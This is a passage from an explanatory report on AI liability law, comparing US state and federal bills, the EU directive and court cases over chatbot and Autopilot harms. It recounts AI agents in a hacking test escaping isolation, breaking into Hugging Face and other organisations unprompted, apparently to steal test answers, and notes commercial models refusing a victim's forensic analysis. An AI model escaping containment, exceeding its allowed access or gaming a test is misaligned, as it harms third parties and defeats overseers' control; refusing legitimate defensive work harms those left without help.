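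If the parcel company's agent had caused the patient's death in California, AB 316 would prevent the agent's developer from defending itself by saying that the agent had acted on its own. The developer could still argue that nobody could have predicted the agent would enter a supplier's network. The law therefore rules out the crudest version of the responsibility gap but still allows Matthias's argument about foresight. The family would also still have to prove negligence or a defect, because the law creates no new right to sue.

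### Duties without compensation

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is meant to prevent catastrophes directly. It applies mainly to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. They must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and publish a report when they release a new model. They have 15 days to tell the state about a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million in penalties for each violation.

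New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, imposes similar duties but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, beginning in 2028.

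These fines are tiny compared with the cost of serious precautions. A developer that saved $2 billion by skipping a precaution would need to commit 2,000 violations in California before the maximum fines cancelled the saving. Skipping the precaution might not even be a violation if the developer's framework never mentioned it, which gives the developer a reason to write a framework that promises little.

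The laws may do more good by producing information. Published frameworks and incident reports would help courts decide whether a developer had been careful, and a company that must report incidents has less choice about whether to record them.

### A shield for catastrophes in Illinois

Illinois lawmakers have also considered protecting developers from lawsuits. SB 3444, introduced by Democratic state senator Bill Cunningham in February 2026, covers "critical harms", meaning the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or at least $1 billion in property damage. A developer would not be liable for such harm if it did not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly and had published its safety protocol and transparency reports. According to BillTrack50, a service that tracks legislation, a developer could also meet the publication requirements by agreeing to follow the EU's safety rules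 or by signing a suitable agreement with a federal agency.

Tolomia (2026) reported in *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits* that OpenAI supported the bill. Anthropic opposed it. The argument for a shield is that developers would know how to avoid ruinous lawsuits and the public would learn more about their safety measures, but publishing a safety plan is much easier than making a model safe.

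The bill would also protect careless developers only when they did the most damage. If carelessness led to 99 serious injuries and little property damage, the victims could sue as usual. At 100 serious injuries, the shield would apply. The developer with $300 billion took the $2 billion precaution under a negligence rule. Under SB 3444, it could publish its reports, skip the precaution and owe nothing, unless a jury decided that knowingly skipping it was reckless.

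Experts told Fortune (2026) that SB 3444 was unlikely to pass. The Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status for SB 3444* (2026) shows that the bill went to a Senate committee on February 18. A rival bill, SB 3261, would make developers liable if a model causes a child's death, injury or severe emotional distress. It would also require reports of incidents that could kill or seriously injure 50 or more people.

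### The Senate hearing of September 2026

Congress's fullest public discussion of liability was a hearing on rogue AI agents, held on September 30, 2026, by a Senate subcommittee led by Josh Hawley. OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face prompted the hearing. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, declined to appear.

Paul Ohm, the law professor who called for strict liability, told senators that victims could already use state negligence and product liability law, and that the Federal Trade Commission could act against unfair or deceptive practices. But he told Liu (2026), in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*, that without new legislation there would be "a lot of confusing case law".

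LaCasse, in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*, describes a proposal to hold both developers and deployers strictly liable when AI agents cause physical injury, death or damage to critical infrastructure. A hospital patient hurt when an agent disabled the power supply would not need to prove which safeguard the developer should have used. The Future of Life Institute similarly defends its model bill on catastrophic harm by arguing that victims can't prove negligence when only a few companies have access to the evidence. The EU addresses that problem by requiring companies to disclose the evidence.

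Ohm also pointed out that criminal laws often require proof of intent, which is hard to establish when an agent commits the act and no human meant it to. The main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, has this problem. The defendant must have acted knowingly or, for some offences, intentionally, according to the law firm Alston & Bird (2026). Courts may treat people as knowing something if they deliberately avoided finding out, but as of July 2026 no court had ruled on whether a company violates the Act when its AI agent hacks on its own.

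Ohm suggested letting people sue developers and deployers under the hacking law when an AI agent commits a cyberattack. The law already lets some hacking victims sue, so the harder problem would be proving that the company had the required knowledge or intent.

Other witnesses wanted Congress to act before anyone was hurt. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the safety research company Apollo Research, called for independent researchers to have the same access as employees throughout a model's development. Daniel Kokotajlo wanted companies to disclose their incident logs and how much computing power they use for safety research. Hawley rejected any exemption from competition law for AI companies. Weil and Friedman both recommend such an exemption so that rivals can cooperate on safety. Several Republicans worried about falling behind China. According to Krishnan, the hearing ended without agreement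 on what to do next.

### Three bills in Congress

Hawley had already proposed a broader bill, the *AI LEAD Act*, in the U.S. Senate with Senator Dick Durbin in 2025. It would treat AI systems as products and give victims four ways to win a case against a developer. They could show that the developer designed the system carelessly, failed to give reasonable warnings, broke an explicit promise about the product, or sold it in a defective and unreasonably dangerous condition. The last route is strict liability. The bill counts unexpected skills and behaviours as part of the system's design.

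For most claims about careless design, victims would have to identify a reasonable alternative design that would have reduced the risk. That would be easy in the pharmacy chatbot's case, since it could have checked a drug database, but much harder for a highly capable model that nobody knows how to make safe. The bill makes an exception if the design was "manifestly unreasonable", which might cover a model that was too dangerous to release in any form.

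A deployer would normally pay only if it had substantially modified the system or deliberately misused it. But if the developer was bankrupt or beyond the court's reach, the court could make the deployer pay instead. The definition of a deployer includes anyone who uses an AI system for personal or commercial purposes, so a small business could in theory have to pay damages the developer owed.

The AI Agent Accountability Act, which Hawley and the Democratic senator Chris Murphy announced in October 2026, concerns only hacking. MeriTalk reports that it would apply parts of the hacking law to operators who knowingly run an agent that recklessly causes damage. Developers would be liable if they knew or had reason to know that an agent could hack but failed to put reasonable safeguards in place. This standard is closer to negligence than to the reckless design Hawley had spoken of, so it would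 be easier to prove. The bill includes both civil and criminal liability, and Murphy said the heads of AI companies could go to prison.

Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act on October 7. The bill would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). That would help people such as the hospital patient, who never bought or used the agent that harmed them.

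The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027. Any bill that has not become law by then will lapse, and its supporters will have to introduce it again.

### Whether federal law would override the states

The AI LEAD Act would override only state laws that conflict with it and would let states protect people more strongly. Other federal proposals would limit the states more. The Great American AI Act, a draft that Representative Lori Trahan released with the Republican representative Jay Obernolte in June 2026, would bar states from regulating AI model development for three years but leave their general laws in place. In exchange, large developers nationwide would have to publish and follow safety plans, report incidents and undergo outside audits, according to *Frequently Asked Questions Great American AI Act* (2026) from Trahan's office.

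Anthropic has circulated a draft bill that would override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). In The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*, Charlie Bullock of LawAI called the bill "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a competing House bill.

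The effect on liability depends on which state laws Congress overrides. If Congress replaced SB 53 with equally strict national rules, victims would lose little, because SB 53 doesn't compensate them. If it also blocked negligence and product liability claims, they could lose their main way to recover anything. Senator Marsha Blackburn's Trump America AI Act, a draft from March 2026, would override some state AI rules but also create new ways to sue. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability, Section 230* (2026) describes claims much like those in the AI LEAD Act.

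### The proposals compared

| Law or proposal | Who is liable | Fault standard | Who may sue | Harms covered | Cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU product liability directive | Manufacturers, including makers of components, and some sellers | Strict, if the product is defective | Injured individuals | Death, injury, private property and data | None |
| California AB 316 | Anyone who developed, modified or used the AI, if existing law makes them liable | Existing law | Existing law | Existing law | None added |
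| California SB 53 and similar state laws | Large developers | Breach of a legal duty; nobody has to be hurt | The state | None; fines only | $1 million per violation in California |
| Illinois SB 3444 | Developers of the most advanced models | Intent or recklessness, once they have published safety documents | Existing law | 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage | Complete shield if the developer qualifies |
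| AI LEAD Act | Developers, and deployers in some cases | Negligence, broken promise, or strict liability for a dangerous defect | Individuals, groups of individuals, attorneys general | Physical, property, financial, reputational and emotional harm | None |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Developers and operators of agents | Lack of reasonable safeguards for developers; knowingly running an agent that recklessly does damage for operators | Attorneys general, to block hacking; prosecutors | Hacking | None announced |
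| CLAIM Act | Developers | Still in draft | People harmed by AI agents | Harm from AI agents | Still in draft |
| Ohm's proposal | Developers and deployers | Strict | Injured people | Death, physical injury, damage to critical infrastructure | None proposed |

### A catastrophe beyond the defendant's means

Uncapped liability does not help victims once a developer has run out of money. The EU directive and the AI LEAD Act can make other companies liable too, but this adds little compensation in a catastrophe. If a deployer worth $20 billion and a developer with $300 billion both paid everything they had, victims of a $1 trillion catastrophe would still receive less than a third of their losses. Making deployers liable might do more for prevention, because a deployer that may have to pay what a bankrupt developer owes victims has a reason to check how safe and solvent the developer is.

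Ohm's proposal would work well for an agent that shuts down one hospital, since a large developer could pay the damages. For a $1 trillion catastrophe, it would give the developer with $300 billion too little reason to take the $2 billion precaution. The AI LEAD Act's negligence route might give a stronger incentive, but victims could choose its strict liability route instead.

The criminal penalties in the AI Agent Accountability Act do not depend on a company's assets, so executives can fear prison even if their company could never pay for the damage. New England bankers similarly took fewer risks when they could lose their own property. This makes the bill unusually relevant to catastrophes, but only those that involve hacking. It would not penalize an executive whose model helped someone make a pathogen.

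None of these laws or bills would make developers insure against a catastrophe or pay for the risk in advance. Experts at a congressional panel in October 2026 discussed compulsory insurance based on the nuclear industry's system. *Panel* (Keith, 2026) reports their concern that different companies' AI systems may share the same weaknesses, so an insurer could face many claims at once.

Anthropic's draft would let the government stop a model before it did any harm, which damages cannot do. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge that the model posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or doing more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. A judge might well block a model that was already helping someone plan an attack, but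 a 1% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe at some unknown time might not count as near-term, even though the expected harm is $10 billion.

### Harm with no single cause

The EU directive is fairly well suited to accidents caused by a few interacting products. When courts judge whether a product is defective, they must consider how other products could foreseeably affect it. If two self-driving cars trained on different road rules blocked an ambulance, neither manufacturer could rely only on tests of its own car. If both cars were defective, the patient could recover full compensation from either manufacturer. The AI LEAD Act is less favorable to victims when a developer and a deployer both contribute to a harm, because each is liable only for the portion its own conduct caused.

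The AI LEAD Act would do better than the EU directive in the hiring example, where thousands of employers use a model that marks down applicants with career gaps. The directive excludes discrimination and purely financial loss, so applicants would have to rely on other laws, such as anti-discrimination law. Under the AI LEAD Act, they could sue the developer together for financial injury, which avoids the problem that no single employer caused the pattern. They would still have to find out why they were rejected and show that the model was defective or carelessly designed.

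Neither the AI LEAD Act nor the EU directive would make Meta pay if its model release led OpenAI to hurry and cause an accident. The AI LEAD Act requires proximate cause, and the EU directive requires a link between a defect and the injury, but Meta's model might have no defect. California's SB 53 would not treat the release's effect on the race between AI developers as a catastrophic risk either, because its definition requires a single incident in which a model helps make a weapon, commits a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes control.

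Gradual harm falls even further outside these laws, because losing a job to a machine that does it better is not a legal injury. Legislatures could respond with taxes, welfare payments or limits on which decisions companies and governments may leave to AI, but a worker could not get any of these by suing.

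## Actual cases of AI harm and who answered for them

Some people have suffered losses from AI that a court can recognise, unlike workers who lose their jobs to machines. The earliest well-known ruling concerned a customer who lost a few hundred dollars.

### A chatbot's promise about a fare

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about discounts for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that passengers could apply up to 90 days after buying a ticket, but Air Canada's rules did not allow claims after travel. Moffatt paid the normal price to fly from Vancouver to Toronto and back, then applied for the discount, and the airline refused.

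Moffatt took Air Canada to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, an online body that settles small disputes. The airline argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot had told Moffatt. The tribunal understood this to mean that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". Air Canada also pointed out that another page of its website gave the correct rule, but the tribunal saw no reason for a customer to trust one page over another. In February 2024, it found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and ordered it to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

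The case took about 15 months. Moffatt had a screenshot of the answer, knew whose chatbot it was, and faced a defendant that could easily pay. The ruling doesn't bind other courts, but it rejected the excuse that a machine acted on its own almost two years before California's AB 316 did so by statute.

### A driver and a carmaker share the blame

In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla through Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot system on. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran through a junction at about 60 miles an hour and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

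McGee settled with the victims. Angulo and the Benavides family also sued Tesla, arguing that it had let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for, had done too little to keep their attention on the road, and had exaggerated what the system could do. Tesla blamed McGee alone, arguing that he had kept his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the system. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami put 67% of the fault on McGee and 33% on Tesla. It set compensation at $129 million, with Tesla responsible for about $43 million, and ordered the company to pay another $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla said it would appeal.

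The jury blamed the driver more, as most people did in the experiments by Awad and colleagues, but it also held Tesla partly responsible. The punitive damages were less than five times Tesla's share of the compensation, well below the ratio that Weil's proposal for near misses would often require.

The verdict came more than six years after the crash. The victims' lawyers had to hire an expert to recover car data that they said Tesla had failed to hand over. In December 2023, after an investigation by the federal road safety agency, Tesla recalled about two million cars to add Autopilot safeguards. The regulator therefore changed the product well before the verdict, but more than four years after the crash.

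### Teenagers and chatbots

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI and Sam Altman that August. Newsmax's *AGs Warn OpenAI After Reports of Chatbot-Linked Deaths* (2025) reports that the parents alleged that the chatbot coached their son on self-harm and that the company put profit above safety when it launched the model he used. In their complaint, they also alleged that OpenAI's systems had flagged hundreds of his messages.

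OpenAI answered in November 2025 that his death had resulted from misuse of ChatGPT. Its terms of use did not allow anyone under 18 to use ChatGPT without a parent's permission, and they prohibited using it for self-harm or bypassing its safeguards. They also said that people used ChatGPT at their own risk. OpenAI added that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had experienced suicidal thoughts for years before.

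The last point bears on whether ChatGPT caused his death, which the parents have to prove. The defence based on the terms of use looks weaker. In American law, people under 18 can usually cancel their contracts, and misuse is a much weaker defence when the company could have foreseen it. OpenAI had built systems to detect conversations about suicide, so it expected some users to have them.

The case was still pending in California's courts in December 2025, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI’s Damning Year Of Legal Battles Exposes Cost Of Moving Fast*. OpenAI changed its product before any ruling, announcing parental controls and alerts for parents when a teenager seemed to be in acute distress within about a week of the suit. The lawsuit was probably only part of the reason. The attorneys general of California and Delaware were also pressing OpenAI about the same deaths, and it was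 negotiating with them over a corporate restructuring.

The misuse defence will be harder to judge where the user deliberately hurt others. CNA's *California sues OpenAI over AI models’ cyberattacks on Hugging Face, other companies* reports more than 30 lawsuits against OpenAI over the Tumbler Ridge shooting. The families will have to persuade a court that OpenAI owed a duty to people it had never dealt with, and that telling the police about the account it had closed would probably have prevented the attack.

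Megan Garcia brought the case that got furthest. Her son Sewell Setzer III, who was 14, died by suicide in February 2024 after long conversations on Character.AI, an app where people talk to invented characters. That October, she sued its owner, Character Technologies, along with the company's founders and Google. According to the Los Angeles Times article *Disney strikes $20-million deal for Character.ai’s assets*, she alleged that he felt he had fallen in love with a chatbot, and that the company did not alert her or offer help when he expressed suicidal thoughts.

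The defendants argued that the US Constitution protects the chatbot's words as speech. In May 2025, Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, declined to accept this at that early stage of the case. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as the lack of proper age checks, but not for claims about the ideas in the conversations. She also let the claims against Google proceed, partly because the company might count as the maker of a component.

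The ruling was good news for future claimants, but it decided only that the case could continue. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle it, along with similar cases in several states, on undisclosed terms. No jury decided whether the app was defective, and other developers can't tell how much the two companies agreed to pay over the deaths. Before the settlement, Character.AI had already stopped under-18s from chatting freely with its characters.

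### When the defendant goes bankrupt

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. Mint reports that the company's owner estimated its assets and liabilities at $50 million to $100 million each, and that it was losing about $8 million to $9 million a month. Investors had valued it at $1 billion in 2023.

Lawsuits were probably not the main cause of Character.AI's bankruptcy. The court papers attribute its losses to the cost of computing power and skilled staff. In August 2025, PYMNTS's *Character.AI Explores Sale or New Funding Amid Rising Costs* reported that the company was already seeking a buyer or more money, with revenue running at about $30 million a year. Its founders had left for Google in 2024, and it had stopped developing its own models. The chief executive also mentioned "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files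 for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. The settlements may have been expensive, and keeping teenagers away from the chatbots may have lost it subscribers. But the company was losing around $100 million a year on ordinary operations, so it would have been in trouble even without the lawsuits.

CNA's *Character.ai to sell app and ongoing business for $24.7 million cash* reports that a new company called Smirks and Pangs, backed by a venture fund, would pay $24.7 million in cash for the app and the business, and that Disney would pay $20 million for a licence to the technology. A bankruptcy judge was due to consider both sales on December 7. Forty-two state attorneys general had tried to block the auction because they feared that a buyer would get children's chat records, according to Engadget's *Character.AI reaches a deal to sell what's left of its brand*. The deal excludes the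 accounts of under-18s.

The two sales would raise $44.7 million in cash, which is less than the lowest estimate of what the company owes. In a bankruptcy, lawyers and secured lenders normally get paid first, and people with injury claims get paid later, alongside ordinary creditors. Several claims are still open, including lawsuits by Kentucky and Pennsylvania. The company hopes to resolve them together through the bankruptcy.

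A company can therefore be judgment-proof without causing a catastrophe. The families who settled in January had also sued Google, which could afford to pay. In 2024, Google had rehired Character.AI's founders and licensed its technology in a deal that news reports put at about $2.7 billion, so much of the company's value had moved to Google before the bankruptcy. Anyone with a later claim may have to show that Google is liable too.

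### The breach of Hugging Face

Unlike the families, who knew which company's chatbot their children had used, Hugging Face did not at first know whom to blame for the break-in of July 2026.

OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could hack. OpenAI (2026) explains that it had switched off the safeguards that normally block dangerous hacking, to measure the models' full ability, and had isolated the test from the internet. The models got out through a flaw in supporting software. They then broke into Hugging Face without being told to, apparently to steal the answers to the test.

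The damage was modest. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that the intruder had reached some internal data and several of the company's credentials, but that the company had found no sign of tampering with the models it hosts for the public. The company had also reported the break-in to the police.

Hugging Face could tell that the intruder was an AI system, but not whose. It tried to analyse a record of more than 17,000 of the intruder's actions with commercial AI models, but they refused because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so it had to use a freely available model on its own computers. OpenAI publicly identified the intruder as its own models on July 21, five days after Hugging Face's announcement and ten days after the break-in began.

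OpenAI's timeline explains the delay. After hearing about the break-in, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17 as a customer worried about its own data. A security alert on July 19 led it to examine what its agents had been doing. The next day, the two companies compared what they knew and found that some of the credentials OpenAI's agents had collected were stolen from Hugging Face.

Cameron's *The five-day gap* points out that however well Hugging Face investigated, the proof was in OpenAI's records. If OpenAI had not checked them, or had kept quiet, there might have been no one to sue. Anthropic then checked its own tests and found that its models had entered three organisations' systems after a mistake left the tests connected to the internet. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) reports that two of the three had noticed nothing. An agent acting for a company that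 kept poor records, or for a criminal, would be much harder to trace.

### Whether anyone committed a crime

Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI’s Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026) observes that what the models did would probably have been a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act if a person had done it. But the Act punishes people who intentionally enter a computer without permission. The models chose the target, and a model can't be charged with a crime. A company's intent is normally that of the people who work for it, and OpenAI's staff intended to run a hacking test in a closed environment. Nothing public suggests that any of them meant the models to enter Hugging Face.

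Cohen and colleagues, who are defence lawyers, think there may be a way around this. One part of the Act applies to anyone who intentionally enters a computer without permission and "recklessly causes damage". They argue that it could be reckless to run a powerful hacking model with its safeguards off and some connection to the outside.

However, that offence still requires the entry to be intentional, and recklessness concerns only the damage. Their two precedents don't remove this difficulty, because both involved intentional acts with unplanned damage. In 1991, an appeals court upheld the conviction of Robert Morris, whose self-copying program spread through university and military computers and did more damage than he had planned. Morris had written the program to get into other people's computers. In a 2021 case, a judge let a car owner sue Porsche over damage caused by a software update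 that the company had sent intentionally.

A prosecutor might do better by arguing that somebody at OpenAI knew what was happening. Its agents had reached the internet in May, and an internal team had noticed at least some of this activity. On June 27, an alert led security staff to a test in which agents were probing the company's internal network, and they decided it didn't need to stop. On July 5, OpenAI discovered that agents had taken control of the supporting software. It closed the gaps it had found and restarted the hacking tests on July 7, and agents reached the internet again the next day. OpenAI admits some early signals could have led it to respond sooner, but says the managers in charge of such incidents had not understood how significant those signals were. If that is true, this sounds more like carelessness than intent.

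Mishcon de Reya suggests that British law may also lack an offence of negligently or recklessly releasing a system that can do serious harm online. The Hawley–Murphy bill would fill much of this gap in the United States.

Cohen and colleagues advise companies to record every decision to switch off a safeguard, including the risks they considered and who approved it, because the record could help rebut a charge of recklessness. Encouraging companies to keep such records would be a useful side effect of the law, since fear of negligence claims can discourage them from doing so.

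### The negligence claim that nobody brought

In a negligence case, Hugging Face would have to prove that OpenAI's carelessness had caused it a foreseeable loss of a kind that courts compensate. It would not have to prove intent.

Much of the evidence of carelessness comes from OpenAI itself. It restarted the tests two days after finding that agents had taken over some of its software. It also ran the automated review system from its commercial products on records of the incident, and reports that the system would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. A jury might ask why the company had not used that system during the tests. OpenAI could reply that blocking a model from hacking would ruin a test of how well it can hack. That is a good reason not to block actions inside the test, but it doesn't justify leaving the test unmonitored or letting the models attack anyone else.

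It is less clear whether OpenAI could have foreseen the incident. OpenAI called it unprecedented, and no group of AI agents was previously known to have attacked another company on its own. But OpenAI's agents had already escaped onto the internet in May. The next developer will find it much harder to argue that such an incident was unforeseeable because, as Cameron points out, OpenAI has now said in writing that it expects them to become more common.

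The claim could also fail because American courts often refuse negligence damages for purely financial losses, and most of Hugging Face's loss seems to have been the cost of investigating and rebuilding its systems. Even if the claim succeeded, a jury might reduce the award because the agents had exploited weaknesses in Hugging Face's own security.

Hugging Face chose not to sue OpenAI. Jacobs, in *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack*, reports that its chief executive, Clément Delangue, instead asked OpenAI to publish complete records of what its models had done and to provide $100 million worth of computing power so that researchers could build better defences. He told CNN that a company of about 200 people had neither the resources nor the wish for a long legal fight with the largest AI developers, according to the Russian-language report *Hugging Face потребовала от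 OpenAI $100 млн после инцидента с ИИ-атакой* (2026).

By late July, OpenAI had not publicly agreed to either request, though Delangue described the talks as good. OpenAI later published a detailed technical report and let two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, examine how the models behaved. It also shut down the main model involved, tightened network controls, and gave Hugging Face special access to its models for defence.

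Delangue's choice may have made more information public than a lawsuit would have, since many lawsuits end in secret settlements, as Garcia's did. But it also shows a weakness in Weil's plan to charge developers for catastrophic risk after a near miss. The plan works only if a victim sues, and a small company may prefer to stay on good terms with a much larger one.

### Others go to court instead

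Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit that the agents had not hacked, brought the first case over the breach, suing OpenAI in San Francisco on September 29. Its founder, Tyler Whitmer, said he wanted "somebody" to sue, after Hugging Face had ruled out a lawsuit and agreed to a takeover by Nvidia (California Political Review, *Advocates sue OpenAI over Hugging Face hack under California anti-hacking law*, 2026). Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* that LASST wants no damages, only an order barring OpenAI and its agents from entering other people's computers without permission. OpenAI calls the case "completely without merit".

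LASST first has to show that it has a right to sue. It argues that it does because it had to divert staff and money to deal with the hack. California's highest court accepted a similar argument in 2023 from a doctors' association suing an insurer, so the claim is plausible.

LASST then has to prove that OpenAI broke California's hacking law. The law, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), covers anyone who "knowingly and without permission" enters a computer system or causes someone else to. LASST relies on AB 316 to stop OpenAI from blaming its agents, but that doesn't prove that OpenAI knew. The complaint therefore also alleges that OpenAI knew hundreds of agents were out of control, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*.

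California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16. He accuses it of misleading the public about safety and of creating a public nuisance, which in California means a harm to a whole community or a large number of people. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that he wants a judge to make the company change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. OpenAI replied that he was singling it out for a problem every major AI developer has.

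The state also wants penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. OpenAI has told the attorney general that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by each of the two OpenAI entities named in the case, the penalties would total only $400,000. The court might count violations differently, such as by the number of people misled, but an order to change its practices would probably matter more to OpenAI than the penalties.

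Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026 over harm to children and other users, and its attorney general wants Altman to be held personally liable. In September, the state asked the judge to stop OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. That request was still pending in mid-November, according to the Hindustan Times article *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. Eight more states sued in October, alleging that ChatGPT had coached users to harm themselves or others.

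The European Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic in October for information about their agents' break-ins. It plans to open formal investigations in December 2026 or January 2027, according to unnamed people quoted in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. The companies may argue that the AI Act exempts research, and the Commission may reply that failing to assess the risks of internal research was a breach. A fine could reach 3% of a company's yearly sales, far more than California's penalties are likely to be, but it would not compensate anyone the agents hacked.

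### Which harms reach a court

| Case | Harm | Who answered for it | Time from harm to outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moffatt v. Air Canada | A lost discount | The deployer paid about C$812 | 15 months |
| Benavides v. Tesla | One death and one serious injury | The driver settled; a jury ordered Tesla to pay $243 million | Over 6 years, before any appeal |
| Garcia v. Character Technologies | One death | The developer and Google settled for an unknown sum | Almost 2 years |
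| Raine v. OpenAI | One death | Nobody yet | No verdict yet |
| Hugging Face breach | Stolen data and repair costs | OpenAI, through disclosure and help with defence | No claim by the victim; other suits pending |

In each of these cases, the victims or their families eventually knew what had happened and which company's system was involved, and the losses were small enough for a large company to pay. The cases share these features partly because lawyers look for a clear injury and a defendant that can pay, and because people who never learn that an AI system harmed them don't sue. We therefore can't infer from these cases what share of all AI harm ends in compensation.

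Few of these cases involve harm spread thinly over many people, but one resembles the earlier hiring example. Derek Mobley, who says that more than 100 employers rejected him, sued Workday, whose software many employers use to screen applicants. In May 2025, a federal judge in California let him pursue an age discrimination claim on behalf of other applicants over 40 across the country. The claim could go ahead as a group claim because Congress had already made age discrimination illegal and allowed workers to sue together.

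Public nuisance claims might address some widespread harms that no such law covers, because a state can sue on behalf of a whole community without tracing each person's injury. In 2019, three companies agreed to pay California cities and counties $305 million to deal with old lead paint in homes, 19 years after the litigation began. Other courts have been less willing to apply public nuisance so broadly. In 2021, Oklahoma's highest court threw out a $465 million nuisance judgment against the drug company Johnson & Johnson over opioids.

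No court has ruled on an AI catastrophe, because none has happened. A $1 trillion loss would be about 4,000 times the $243 million award against Tesla, so even the largest of these outcomes is little evidence of how courts would handle a catastrophe. But on November 12, according to Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, a group of nonprofits asked a San Francisco court to act before a catastrophe happens by stopping Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from developing or releasing new models. The nonprofits cite past cyberattacks and warnings by the companies' leaders that AI could destroy humanity.

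A court order halting all five companies would avoid the problem of collecting damages after a disaster, and it would not put any one company at a disadvantage to the others. But judges normally want proof that a particular harm is likely before they forbid something, and the companies' leaders disagree widely about the odds. A court that granted the order would also have to decide when each company could start again. That would require judging the safety of unreleased models, and the court has no technical staff to do this.
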